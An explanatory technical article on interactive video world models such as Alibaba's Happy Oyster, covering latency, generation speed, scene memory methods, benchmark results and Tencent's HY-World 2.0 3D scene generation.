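To produce 24 frames per second, a model has an average of 41.7 milliseconds per frame, but individual frames can take longer to arrive. For example, a model that delivers twelve frames together every half second meets the target.

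A model can generate video as fast as it plays and still respond late to a key press. Suppose it reads the user's commands at the start of each chunk, takes exactly as long to generate the chunk as the chunk takes to play, and starts the next one immediately. The user waits the length of one chunk if the key press arrives just before a chunk starts, and nearly two if it arrives just after.

| Frames per chunk | Shortest wait | Longest wait |
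|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 s | 0.33 s |
| 12 | 0.50 s | 1.00 s |
| 16 | 0.67 s | 1.33 s |
| 40 | 1.67 s | 3.33 s |

Network delay adds to the wait. Faster chips shorten generation time, but even if generation were instant, a command could still have to wait for the current chunk to finish playing.

Smaller chunks shorten the delay but lower the frame rate, because each chunk needs its own rounds of noise removal. Huang and colleagues measured a delay of 0.69 seconds and a speed of 17 frames per second with three latent frames per chunk. With one latent frame per chunk, the delay fell to 0.45 seconds and the speed to 8.9 frames per second, too slow for video meant to play at 16.

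Some researchers instead have the model work on several consecutive frames at once, nearly finishing the first while the last is still mostly noise. This reduces the build-up of errors, but the next few frames are already partly made when the user presses a key, so Huang and colleagues consider the method poorly suited to live control.

Alibaba says that the world responds immediately, but gives no figure for the delay. Directing's rewind function uses four-second blocks, which are probably save points that each cover several chunks. If each block were a single chunk of 96 frames, an instruction would take at least four seconds to show under the assumptions above, and a key press in Adventure would be useless.

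### Open models on one GPU

Xu and colleagues timed ten open models on a single Nvidia H20, averaging twenty runs for each. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market, and it has much less computing power than an H100. The last column is calculated from their figures for chunk length and speed.

| Model | Picture size | Frames per second needed | Frames per second achieved | Time per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
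| Yume 1.5 | 1280 × 704 | 16 | 6.49 | 4.9 s |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 640 × 352 | 12 | 6.26 | 1.9 s |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 1280 × 704 | 17 | 5.34 | 7.5 s |
| minWM | 832 × 480 | 16 | 3.97 | 4.0 s |
| Lyra 2.0 | 832 × 480 | 16 | 2.31 | 34.6 s |
| LingBot-World | 832 × 480 | 16 | 1.79 | 6.7 s |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 832 × 480 | 16 | 1.75 | 9.1 s |
| HY-World 1.5 | 832 × 480 | 24 | 1.30 | 12.3 s |
| SANA-WM-AR | 1280 × 704 | 16 | 0.93 | 25.8 s |
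| SANA-WM | 1280 × 704 | 16 | 0.81 | 69.1 s |

None of the models generated video as fast as it plays. Matrix-Game 2.0 came closest, producing low-resolution video at about half its playback rate. Ying and colleagues report that Matrix-Game 3.0 runs at 40 frames per second at 720p, more than seven times its speed in these results. The higher figure presumably comes from better chips or several working together. A speed in a product announcement therefore means little unless the hardware is known.

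Better software can close some of the gap. *Light Interaction* (2026) made HY-WorldPlay 2.59 times as fast and Matrix-Game 3.0 1.61 times as fast without retraining either. If Matrix-Game 3.0 sped up as much on an H20, it would reach about 8.6 frames per second, half the required rate.

The table also gives a rough idea of what Happy Oyster requires. Its video, at 1296 by 720 pixels and 24 frames per second, amounts to 22.4 million pixels a second. Yume 1.5, the best open model on this measure, generated 5.85 million. Unless Happy Oyster enlarges a smaller picture, Alibaba must have a much more efficient model, faster chips or several chips per user.

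### ABot-World-0 on a desktop computer

ABot-World-0 shows how much engineering it takes to make an interactive world model fast. It has five billion parameters and is based on Wan2.2, another general video generator from Alibaba. No public evidence shows that Happy Oyster shares its design. Different parts of Alibaba built the two models, and the ABot-World Team treats Happy Oyster as a competing model of unknown size.

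Wan2.2 could make plausible video but had not learned what a key press should do. To teach it, the team needed video with matching commands. Commercial games were the largest source, because software can play them automatically and record every command with the picture. The team also used simulated scenes and internet videos. The internet videos had no recorded key presses, so the team estimated how the camera moved and worked out which keys would have produced that movement. These labels are less accurate, but the videos show real weather, light and streets. Automatic checks removed loading screens, death scenes and other unusable footage.

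The finished model generates video at 1280 by 704 pixels on one RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card. At first, the model didn't fit in the card's memory. Each chunk has three latent frames, which become twelve video frames.

| Setup | Generator time per chunk | Decoder time per chunk | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Out of memory | Out of memory | None |
| Faster attention and a smaller decoder | 1,191 ms | 78 ms | 9.1 |
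| Also 8-bit numbers | 845 ms | 76 ms | 12.4 |
| Also faster position calculations | 787 ms | 72 ms | 13.3 |
| 4-bit numbers in place of 8-bit | 639 ms | 73 ms | 15.8 |

The generator takes most of the time in every version that runs. Storing its parameters as 8-bit numbers makes each calculation faster but less exact, and 4-bit numbers make it faster and less exact still. The team advertises up to 16 frames per second, which requires the 4-bit version. The 8-bit version, the team's default for good quality, produces about 13.

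The team reports a delay of 1.2 seconds between a key press and the first frame that responds to it. This is about what we would expect from the chunk size, since each chunk takes 0.76 seconds at 15.8 frames per second. If a player presses a key halfway through a chunk, the model needs 0.38 seconds to finish that chunk and another 0.76 to generate the next, or 1.14 seconds in total. A player would find that delay sluggish in a fight but might accept it on a walk. To reach 24 frames per second with the same chunk size, the card would have to finish each chunk in half a second.

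### Adding sound

Happy Oyster also has to produce sound in time with the picture. If a separate model added the sound afterwards, the user would have to wait for it, and the detective's footsteps might not match her feet. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has published a way to generate the two together by adding a joint sound-and-picture branch to an existing video generator (ALIVE Team, 2026, *ALIVE*). Sound and picture share a time scale, and attention links them at matching times, so the network can place the sound of a step when the foot lands.

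ALIVE is an ordinary video generator. A live system that generated sound the same way would have to finish it chunk by chunk, and a chunk might end in the middle of a word. The system would then have to complete the word in the same voice in the next chunk, even if the user had just typed an instruction for the two characters to stop arguing.

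## Keeping places and characters the same

Suppose the detective walks past a red door. The user turns away, looks around a market for 30 seconds, then turns back. At 24 frames per second, the model has generated 720 frames since the door was last visible. If its cache covers only the last few seconds, it no longer holds any frame that showed the door. The prompt and the latest frames still make a door likely at that spot, but nothing in them indicates that it was red. The model generates something plausible, which might be a green door or a shop window.

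*WORLDMEM* (Xiao, Lan and colleagues) attributes many failures of long-term consistency, especially in the layout of a place, to this limited window. Si, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *SceneMemBench*. They gave six open models recorded video of a camera moving through a scene, had each model generate the camera's return to something it had passed, and compared the last generated frame with the real one. Their similarity score uses an image-recognition network and reaches 1 when the network's descriptions of the two pictures match. Over 48 recordings, Skywork's Matrix-Game 3.0 averaged 0.834 when given the whole recording. It did no better with the last two seconds (0.557) than with a single frame (0.561).

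### Keeping everything, or a summary

The obvious remedy is a longer context. The system stores every earlier frame, and attention searches all of them whenever the model generates a chunk. This needs no separate lookup, but the amount of computation keeps growing. In WorldCrafter, a world model from Tencent and Peking University, each latent frame has 960 patches at 640 by 384 pixels (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Thirty seconds of video at 16 frames per second comes to 120 latent frames, or 115,200 patches. WorldCrafter's generator handles 14,640 at a time, including the new chunk.

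*Matrix-Game 3.0* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rejects searching only the old chunks that most resemble the new one, although this could save computation. In the early rounds of noise removal, the new chunk is still mostly noise, so the model can't reliably identify similar old chunks. A model that uses only a few rounds has little chance to recover from a bad choice.

Another remedy is to compress the history. Some systems store older frames in coarser detail, and others keep a running summary of fixed size. The computing load then stays level however long the session lasts, but the system has to discard details before anyone knows which will matter, and it can easily lose something as small as a brass knocker. In Si and colleagues' test, SANA-WM, which combines a running summary with ordinary attention, scored 0.399 with the full recording and 0.404 with only the last two seconds. The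 full recording did improve its results on some other measures, and results from one model aren't enough to rule out compression.

### Matrix-Game 3.0 and lookup by camera position

A street doesn't move, so the system can use the camera's position to find earlier frames of it. The system stores each old latent frame with the camera's position and direction. Before generating a chunk, it uses the user's commands to work out where the camera is about to go, then retrieves old frames that covered the same space. When the detective turns back, it retrieves the frames with the red door rather than those of the market.

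Yu and colleagues calculate the match with a method they took from Matrix-Game 3.0. They fill the space in front of the upcoming camera with a grid of 10 × 10 × 10 points, at depths from 0.1 to 30 metres, and count how many of these points an old camera also had in its field of view:

overlap = shared points / 1000

This takes little compute because it uses only camera positions, and the generator reads just a few of the stored frames. But the count doesn't account for walls, so a camera inside the house, pointed at the back of the red door, could share hundreds of points with a camera in the street without having shown the red paint. The lookup also depends on accurate positions. If the picture turns less than the command specified, the system could store the frame with the wrong position.

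Wang and colleagues first considered feeding the retrieved frames into the generator layer by layer through a separate branch. This made retrieval more stable, but the model learned slowly because the branch's features didn't align with those of the main network. Their final design puts the retrieved frames, the recent frames and the new chunk into one sequence. A patch in the new chunk that will become part of the door can then use the red paint in the retrieved frames, through the same attention that links the patch to the previous chunk.

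Retrieved frames are the model's own output, so they contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues prepare the model for this by recording its errors during training and putting them back into the history:

δ = x̂ − x

x̃ = x + γδ

Here x is a clean latent from a training video, x̂ is the model's estimate of it and δ is the error. The training program stores these errors, picks one at random and adds it to a past frame at strength γ. The model must then predict the correct continuation from the damaged frame x̃. The researchers also disturb the retrieved memories slightly. They report stable memory over sequences of about a minute.

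### Adding shape: 3D memory and WorldCrafter

A system can also record where each visible surface lies in space. In *Matrix-Game 3.5* (2026), Si and colleagues describe how Skywork's next model does this with patches. A separate network estimates the distance to every surface, and the system uses these distances to place old patches at 3D coordinates. It then projects them into the upcoming view, keeping the nearest surface wherever two overlap. The generator uses the result, which has gaps, as a guide. The user still gets video, whereas Tencent's HY-World 2.0 delivers the 3D scene itself.

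Yu and colleagues measured how long such a memory takes to run. For each chunk, estimating depth took 0.409 seconds and projecting the old frames took 0.937, a total of 1.346 seconds. Their chunks have 33 frames and last about 2.1 seconds, so memory alone would take almost two thirds of the available time. However, they were measuring a rival approach, and Matrix-Game 3.5 does run in real time. Errors in the estimated distances are another difficulty, because they put the door in the wrong place.

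WorldCrafter replaces the explicit coordinates with a learned memory. It stores every latent frame with its camera position. Before each chunk, it selects the latest frame and eight others that together cover four camera positions along the upcoming path. It chooses the eight one at a time, each time adding the frame that most raises the lowest coverage among the four views. Suppose ten old frames show the left half of the house front and one shows the right half, with the door. WorldCrafter would choose the frame with the door early, because another view of the left half adds nothing, whereas ranking frames by their individual overlap could fill all eight places with the left half.

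An encoder then combines the nine frames. Its designers had trained it to draw a scene from new viewpoints, so it can already capture some information about both shape and appearance. A readout network extracts what is relevant to the four upcoming camera positions from the encoded memory and compresses it to the size of four latent frames. The generator receives this with the recent frames. Encoding and readout take 0.062 seconds per chunk.

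Yu and colleagues tested the design by changing one part at a time. The scores measure how different a place looked on the return visit, so lower is better.

| Version | Difference on return |
|---|---|
| Four retrieved frames in place of the learned memory | 0.497 |
| Readout that ignores the upcoming camera positions | 0.333 |
| Encoder fixed during the last training stage | 0.305 |
| Old frames ranked by individual overlap | 0.296 |
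| Full design | 0.255 |

The learned memory made by far the biggest difference. But the encoder takes in nine frames, while the version without it used only four, so some of the gain may come from having more views.

The best of eight competing models scored 0.487 on the same test, which Yu and colleagues designed. They also ran the faster, distilled version of WorldCrafter on *Orbia*, an outside benchmark by Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026). One part of Orbia tests the red-door problem by comparing places that first appeared during the session with the same places on a later visit. WorldCrafter scored 84.77 out of 100 on this part, compared with 70.28 for the best model that Lu and colleagues had tested.

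That earlier leader, SolarWM-H3, uses no 3D geometry. Lyra 2.0 and Voyager both use it, but Lyra 2.0 scored 70.25 and Voyager came last of the 19 world models with 43.72. Storing geometry evidently isn't necessary for a good memory and doesn't guarantee one.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WorldCrafter's nine frames may miss details visible only from a narrow range of angles, and the knocker could be one of them. The video also drifts, so a street can change slowly over several visits. The distilled version needs a machine with four GPUs to reach 16 frames per second at 640 by 384 pixels.

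### The woman in grey and the broken window

Looking up past frames by camera position works poorly for people, because they move. If a woman in a grey coat walks out of view and the user meets her again three streets away, the frames that show her coat are stored under the first street's position. A lookup at the new position would return pictures of the new street without her. A 3D memory could make a worse mistake and place a copy of her where she once stood. Yu and colleagues note that explicit spatial memories handle moving scenes poorly.

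Yu and colleagues rely on training instead. They added synthetic videos of moving subjects, after which the model followed people and animals more reliably but sometimes smeared textures. The distilled system therefore uses a network trained with the synthetic videos for the first five rounds of noise removal and one trained only on real footage for the last round. They show examples of subjects that leave the view and come back looking the same. Happy Oyster's users can attach a reference picture in Directing, which is a simpler form of character memory. The picture stays valid wherever the character goes, but it can't record later changes, such as a torn sleeve.

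Events are even harder to keep consistent. If the user breaks the window beside the red door and walks off, the history contains frames of the same window both whole and broken. WorldCrafter's selection rule uses recency only to break ties, so an older frame with slightly better coverage could make the window whole again. Some things should also change with time. A car that was crossing the junction should be gone after 30 seconds.

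A few researchers store the state of the world separately from its pictures. In *Streaming Multi-Agent Autoregressive Diffusion Model with World State Registers*, Mo, Li and colleagues give their model learned entries for shared facts and each agent's status. The model updates these entries after every chunk, and training ties them to agent statistics, a bird's-eye view and a text description. PERSIST, the model in *Beyond Pixel Histories*, simulates a changing, hidden 3D scene and generates frames from it. If an object broke, models like these could change its record from "whole" to "broken", so the generator would not have to rely on conflicting old pictures.

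### How SceneMemBench tested Happy Oyster

SceneMemBench tests memory of places. Its recorded scenes are static, so it doesn't test characters or events. It uses four camera movements. In two, the camera returns to an earlier view, either by turning away and back or by turning a full circle. In the other two, it shows a familiar place from a new position, either by moving forward and looking back or by moving elsewhere and turning towards an object it passed.

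Si and colleagues ran two kinds of test. In the controlled test, they gave the six open models recorded history, as in the two-second comparison, using 600 camera paths from 33 Unreal Engine scenes. In the second, each model generated a whole session from one picture, in 60 cases. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash compared the first frame with the frame when the camera returned, and gave separate scores from 0 to 1 for whether the place, its appearance and its geometry matched.

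The researchers tested Happy Oyster and Genie 3 through their websites, and only on whole sessions. These are the results.

| Model | Seen view: place | Look | Geometry | New view: place | Look | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
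| Happy Oyster | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| SANA-WM | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Zing-World 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Happy Oyster ranks in the top half, close to Matrix-Game 3.0 and well behind Genie 3. On the scale Gemini used, 0.5 means that agreement and disagreement roughly balance, so a user who turns back in Happy Oyster can expect to recognise the street but find much of it changed. Happy Oyster did worst when walking forward and looking back, scoring 0.19 for geometry. Genie 3 also scored low on this test, at 0.30.

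These numbers are rough. Each movement had only 15 cases per model, and Gemini's preferences on geometry matched human ones in only 62% of the comparisons for the look-back movement. A low score also doesn't prove forgetting, since the camera may have stopped in the wrong place or the picture may have decayed on the way. For example, Matrix-Game 3.5 led the open models on four of six measures for new views when it was given a recorded history. When it had to generate the whole session, its geometry score for new views fell to 0.13, although its developers report strong consistency on return visits. Happy Oyster had no controlled test, so the effects of its memory can't be separated from those of its steering.

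The whole-session test is also easier than the red door example in one way. It always returns to something in the opening picture, which a system could keep permanently, whereas the door appeared later. On Orbia's test of places that first appear after the opening picture, Happy Oyster scored 46.31 and ranked 16th of the 19 world models.

### What Alibaba has disclosed

Alibaba says that a Happy Oyster world "remains coherent" as the user moves beyond the original frame, but it does not name a memory mechanism in its announcement. Lu and colleagues list the model's use of 3D geometry as unconfirmed.

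*HappyOyster*, an article by Lao Guo's Learning Space that a developer site republished in condensed form, attributes the stability to a "persistent state-reuse mechanism". Alibaba's announcement doesn't mention one, so the claim is unconfirmed. The article says the mechanism reuses the state of the previous frame. That keeps objects from jumping between frames but wouldn't recover a door from 30 seconds earlier, so the mechanism wouldn't explain much even if the claim were true.

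The closest thing to a technical document for Happy Oyster is a paper on other work at Alibaba Token Hub. *World-in-Context* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-billion-parameter world model with a streaming version that permanently keeps the opening frames and a sliding window of recent ones. It has no separate way to retrieve older frames. The paper shows examples in which landmarks reappear correctly, but this design would lose the red door once the window had moved past it. The paper is a study of control methods built on Alibaba's open Wan2.2 model, and it isn't presented as a description of a finished product. Happy Oyster may use the same simple memory or a different one, and its test scores are compatible with several of the methods above.

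## How well it follows commands

In the memory tests, a low score could mean that Happy Oyster had not kept the street consistent or that the camera had stopped in the wrong place. WBench scores the steering separately. Ying and colleagues at Fudan University and the Chinese delivery company Meituan published it in May 2026. It has 289 cases, each with an opening picture, a description and a series of commands. Of the 1,058 commands, or turns, 57% are for movement, 20% have the character do something, 17% change the surroundings and 6% switch between first and third person.

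The researchers scored 20 models on 22 measures, but only the nine models that take text commands ran every case. Happy Oyster and the ten others with camera or keyboard control ran only the 158 navigation cases. Happy Oyster offered no programming interface at the time, so an AI agent operated its website. The agent entered the prompt and picture, held each key for five seconds and downloaded the video. Most cases have four turns or fewer, so a typical run lasted at most 20 seconds.

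### From a video to a score

The testers had only the finished video, so they used a program called MegaSaM to estimate the camera's position and direction in every frame. They then constructed the path that the commands implied. The W key gives a straight line, and an arrow key gives a turn or, in third person, an arc around the character.

The commands don't specify how far to walk in five seconds, so the testers take the implied path's length and turning angle from the model's own video. A model can get full marks whether it moves slowly or quickly, as long as it goes the right way. If it hardly moves, the testers use a path of fixed length instead, so it loses points for standing still.

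Next, they place 20 evenly spaced points along each turn of both paths and compare the matching points:

position error = min( E_pos / max(L, 0.5), 1 )

rotation error = min( E_rot / max(R, 10°), 1 )

accuracy = 1 − (position error + rotation error) / 2

E_pos is the overall distance between the two paths, and E_rot is the overall difference in direction. L is the length of the path in the video, and R is its total rotation. Dividing by L and R makes a small error count less on a long path than on a short one.

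The other half of the score is consistency. Two presses of W should produce the same movement, and S should produce its mirror image. The testers compare all such pairs within a case, using the same kind of error, and subtract the average mismatch from 1. The navigation score is the average of accuracy and consistency, multiplied by 100.

Meituan's LongCat team, which created the benchmark, gives an example on the project page. A man stands between rows of vines, and the commands move him forward, right, back and left. Happy Oyster got 98.5 for accuracy and 91.2 for consistency, for an average score of 94.8. Genie 3 got 57.5 and 6.9, for an average score of 32.2.

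Another example shows a weakness in the formula. LongCat-Video, Meituan's own video generator, had to look left twice and then right twice in a museum. Its accuracy was only 19.9, but its movements matched each other so well that it scored 92.6 for consistency and 56.2 overall. A case with no repeated or opposite commands automatically gets full marks for consistency. A score of 60 is therefore poor, and even the worst of the 20 models, LongCat-Video, averaged 63.1. Its last place gives no sign that the testers favoured their employer.

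The score is also a poor measure of delay. It is based on the character's path, not its timing, so waiting a second before setting off doesn't lower the score on the first turn. A delay lowers the score only if movement from one turn continues into the next. *WorldMark* (2026), another benchmark, criticises trajectory scores for this reason and measures response time separately.

### Second of twenty for navigation

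These are Happy Oyster's results on the navigation cases, with five models for comparison.

| Model | Navigation | Video quality | Setting | Consistency | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HY-World 1.5 | 87.5 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 86.9 | 66.3 |
| Happy Oyster | 85.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 | 84.3 | 63.5 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 83.5 | 75.5 | 63.7 | 74.5 | 59.4 |
| LingBot-World | 79.8 | 78.9 | 72.6 | 89.9 | 71.2 |
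| Genie 3 | 73.3 | 75.2 | 72.5 | 82.6 | 65.7 |
| Kling 3.0 | 70.3 | 81.4 | 91.0 | 83.7 | 69.3 |

Only HY-World 1.5, a Tencent model that generates video, followed movement commands better than Happy Oyster. Happy Oyster's lead of 11.8 points over Genie 3 is large, and Xu and colleagues found a similar gap in their action scores (88.22 against 76.31). Its 2.4-point gap with HY-World 1.5 is harder to interpret, because the scores come without margins of error. Ying and colleagues checked their measures against the preferences of 400 crowd workers, and the rankings agreed closely. But each check covered only four to six models, so we can't tell from them whether a user would notice a difference of 2.4 points.

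The setting score measures how well the video matches the description. Happy Oyster scored highest of the eleven models with camera or keyboard control, but far below Kling 3.0. It scored 91.1 for keeping the character's appearance and way of moving, but only 57.4 for the scene. Half of the scene score depends on whether something the description places out of view, such as a river behind the camera, ever appears. The AI judge watched only the first turn, and five seconds of walking forward would seldom reveal a river behind the walker. Kling scored 89.0 under the same rule, so the rule alone doesn't explain Happy Oyster's result.

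Newer models have overtaken Happy Oyster overall. It was sixth of 20 on the project page's original leaderboard. By August it was tenth of 30, with a navigation score of 84.9, according to *Alaya-EVOKE* (2026). *EchoWM* (2026) reports 87.9 for the fast version of its model. *Zing-0.5* (2026) reports that its five-billion-parameter model scores 84.2 for navigation, about the same as Happy Oyster, and 73.8 for physics, about ten points more.

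That comparison may be unfair to the current product. Happy Oyster's other four scores on the August leaderboard are identical to those from May, so the leaderboard's testers had probably not tried version 1.0, which came out in June.

Ying and colleagues swap the names of the two modes and describe Wandering as exploration by the model itself. But they steered with movement keys, so they almost certainly used the mode that Alibaba now calls Adventure.

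### Good steering and ordinary physics

Happy Oyster came second for navigation but fourteenth for physics. Ying and colleagues found that navigation and physics scores were almost unrelated across the 20 models, with a correlation of −0.15. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores rise together perfectly, and 0 that they have no linear relation. Navigation was also nearly unrelated to video quality (−0.12) and consistency (−0.05).

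With so few models, the true correlation between navigation and physics could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.31. Clip generators such as Kling lower the correlation because they score poorly on navigation but well on physics. Among the eleven models with camera or keyboard control, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.25. The results rule out a strong link between the two, but a modest one is still possible.

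The two scores can diverge because the navigation formula has no term for obstacles. A character can follow W perfectly by walking straight through a table, but loses points for stepping around it because that departs from the implied path. The researchers tried to choose routes that a character could really walk, so this shouldn't happen often. The physics score does penalise passing through objects, as well as objects that appear from nowhere and snow that shows no footprints.

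*WorldExam* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested such reactions more directly. The prompts specified only how a character should move, and the model had to generate what followed. The character should climb if there were stairs ahead, and if somebody stood in the way, one of the two should give way. Models with keyboard control moved their characters more precisely than text-driven ones, but the surroundings often failed to react. This fits the WBench result, although this part of the test included only two keyboard-controlled models, and Happy Oyster wasn't one of them.

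Good steering doesn't guarantee a stable third-person view either. WBench tracks the character's position on screen and lowers the score if the character drifts around the frame or disappears. Matrix-Game 3.0 came third for navigation but scored only 13.3 on this measure, the lowest of the eleven models. Ying and colleagues also cite HY-World 1.5 as an example and rank it eighth for view stability, but it is fifth in their table, with 62.5. Happy Oyster did well at both navigation and view stability. Its 75.0 for stability was third among the eleven and well above Genie 3's 54.5.

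### Instructions typed while the video runs

Directing depends on how well the model carries out typed instructions. WBench tests this skill with commands such as "rain begins". An AI judge answers five yes-or-no questions about each, including whether the event happened, whether it finished and whether the details were right. Kling 3.0 scored 81.4 for events and 85.6 for characters' actions, while the nine text-driven models averaged 62.9 and 59.4. WBench didn't test Happy Oyster on these commands, so its results there don't measure how well Directing works.

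A benchmark from August fills much of this gap. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *StreamAV-Bench*, tested 13 systems that generate video with sound, and ran Happy Oyster through its website. In 160 of the scenarios, the system receives an opening description and then five new instructions, one every 30 seconds, during a three-minute video. One scenario starts with a pale loaf baking in a kitchen oven:

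| Time | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 30 s | A hand turns the oven to a higher setting |
| 60 s | The heat shimmer in the oven grows stronger |
| 90 s | Rain begins to streak the window |
| 120 s | The baker pulls the window shut with a click |
| 150 s | The crust turns golden brown |

Liu and colleagues don't say which Happy Oyster mode they used. It was probably Directing, because users steer that mode with text and Alibaba limits it to three minutes. They cite Alibaba's product release as accessed on 16 July, so they probably tested version 1.0 or later.

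Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each change clearly took place, with separate judgements for picture and sound. A change that started but never reached the requested result counted as a failure. In the last two columns, a failure counts as a 30-second wait.

| System | Visible changes achieved | Sound changes achieved | Average wait, picture | Average wait, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Oyster | 51.8% | 48.8% | 22.0 s | 21.9 s |
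| PixVerse R1 | 35.0% | 46.6% | 24.0 s | 20.9 s |
| Odyssey-2 | 27.4% | 30.8% | 26.8 s | 25.6 s |
| SWIFT | 24.6% | 27.6% | 25.2 s | 25.2 s |
| OmniForcing | 5.3% | 31.6% | 29.1 s | 23.0 s |

Happy Oyster made more of the requested changes than any other system, and more than twice the average for visible changes (24.3%). But the competition was fairly weak. Ten of the 13 systems used a separate program to add sound, and neither Genie 3 nor Kling was tested.

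Happy Oyster failed to make almost half of the requested visible changes. If each instruction had an independent 51.8% chance of success, a director who needed five changes would get all five on the first try in about one session in 27. The test didn't allow retries, but in practice the director could rewind after a failure and try again. At that success rate, each change would take about two attempts on average.

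When Happy Oyster made a visible change, it took 14.5 seconds on average. Much of that may be the time the event needs, for example when bread browns, so the figure isn't comparable with the delay after a key press. SWIFT was faster, at 10.3 seconds, but it succeeded less than half as often. The researchers measured these times on the video's timeline, which excludes network delay.

On a scale from 1 to 5, Happy Oyster scored 2.80 for keeping the characters and surroundings the same while following an instruction, slightly below the best system's 2.96. 量子位 described a better result in the quarrel on stage, where the faces, clothes and set stayed the same through the hug. Happy Oyster scored highest on instructions that depend on earlier ones, such as browning the loaf at the higher oven setting, but its score was only 2.82.

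Liu and colleagues also had each system generate three minutes of video from a single description, with no further instructions. Happy Oyster matched the visual part of the description best, scoring 3.57 out of 5. Its scores on individual requirements changed by an average of 0.51 points between the first and last 30 seconds, compared with 0.30 for the steadiest system.

The AI judge's decisions about which changes had succeeded agreed well with human preferences (a rank correlation of 0.90 for picture and 0.91 for sound). However, the published success rates for each system average all kinds of visible change. Across the 13 systems, characters' actions scored somewhat higher than changes to objects or surroundings. In October 2026, *Oneira* introduced InteractionBench, a newer test of actions described in text, but did not include Happy Oyster in its comparison.

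## Tencent's HY-World 2.0: generating 3D files instead of video

Tencent released HY-World 2.0 on the day Alibaba unveiled Happy Oyster. Like Happy Oyster, it starts from a sentence or a picture, and Tencent also calls it a world model. But HY-World 2.0 takes about twelve minutes to generate and save a 3D scene, which ordinary graphics software can then draw without the AI model.

According to the technical report, *HY-World 2.0* (HY-World Team, 2026), HY-World 1.0 built 3D scenes, version 1.5 generated interactive video, and version 2.0 builds 3D scenes again. WBench and SceneMemBench compared Happy Oyster with the video version, HY-World 1.5 (also known as HY-WorldPlay), so its scores don't apply to HY-World 2.0.

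### Triangles and soft blobs

HY-World 2.0 saves its scenes in two forms. One is a mesh, which stores surfaces as flat polygons, usually triangles. A plain rectangular wall needs four corner points and two triangles, plus a colour or a picture of stone to cover them. Most video games draw their worlds this way.

The other form is a cloud of Gaussian splats. Each splat is a soft-edged ellipsoid, for which HY-World 2.0 needs 14 numbers in the usual encoding: three for position, three for size, four for rotation, one for opacity and three for colour. In the team's tests, a finished scene had about 1.4 million splats, or about 77 megabytes before compression at four bytes per number.

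To draw a pixel, the software goes through the splats that cover it, from nearest to farthest, and adds up their colours:

colour = Σ c(k) · σ(k) · T(k)

T(1) = 1, and T(k+1) = T(k) · (1 − σ(k))

In this formula, c is a splat's colour, σ is its opacity at that pixel, and T is the share of the pixel that nearer splats have left uncovered. Suppose ivy hangs in front of a door. An ivy splat with an opacity of 0.6 supplies 60% of the pixel's colour and leaves 40%. A door splat with an opacity of 0.9 then supplies 90% of that remainder, or 36% of the total, and whatever is behind the door supplies the last 4%.

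The picture depends only on the saved scene and the camera, so a user who turns away from the red door and comes back 30 seconds later sees exactly the same door, whereas Happy Oyster has to generate it again. The saved scene also keeps any mistakes, so if the lettering on a sign came out smeared, it will be smeared on every visit.

An artist can also edit the scene, for example by selecting a well's splats and changing one coordinate of each to move it two metres to the left. Selecting them is hard because the file is one continuous scene and doesn't record which splats belong to the well. Moving the well may also leave a hole in the ground, since no picture showed what was underneath. Some newer products avoid this problem by building scenes from separate objects. Yicai's *影眸科技发布世界生成模型Hyper3D WorldGen* (2026) describes one that takes a photograph, makes a 3D model of each main object in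 it, and works out the object's position, size and direction.

Collisions require the mesh because a splat fades out gradually and has no edge for a character to bump into. To make the mesh, HY-World 2.0 measures the distance to the splats from many camera positions, combines the measurements into a 3D grid, and places triangles where the grid shows a surface. It then removes loose fragments and simplifies the result. In a game, the player would see the splats while the engine used the invisible mesh to detect collisions. Where the simplified mesh doesn't quite match the splats, a character might stop short of a wall or put a hand through a railing.

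### From a sentence to a scene

The HY-World team timed each step on Nvidia H20 chips.

| Step | What it produces | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Panorama | A picture of the whole surroundings from one point | 15 s |
| Path planning | Up to 35 camera paths | 182 s |
| Expansion | New pictures along those paths | 286 s |
| Reconstruction and alignment | 3D points for the visible surfaces | 102 s |
| Splat training | The finished scene | 127 s |
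| Total | | 712 s |

This takes nearly twelve minutes, though the report describes it as only ten. The work is also spread over several chips, and the report doesn't specify how many the whole run uses.

The panorama covers 360 degrees horizontally and extends from straight up to straight down. If the user supplies a photograph, a diffusion model fills in the rest of the surroundings. Version 1.0 required the camera's field of view, while the new model infers how the photograph fits into the panorama from the picture itself. The left and right edges of the panorama must meet, so the model treats them as adjacent while it removes noise, and the software blends the seam afterwards.

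A panorama shows only what is visible from one spot, so it misses the backs of objects. The planning step first estimates how far away everything is, which gives a rough 3D copy of the scene. Other models pick out landmarks and obstacles, and navigation software marks the ground where a person could walk. The planner, WorldNav, then lays out camera paths that avoid collisions. Some circle the main objects, some head for the farthest reachable point, and others aim at surfaces that look stretched in the rough copy because the panorama barely showed them. Training splats on the panorama alone, without these paths, left huge holes in the scenes.

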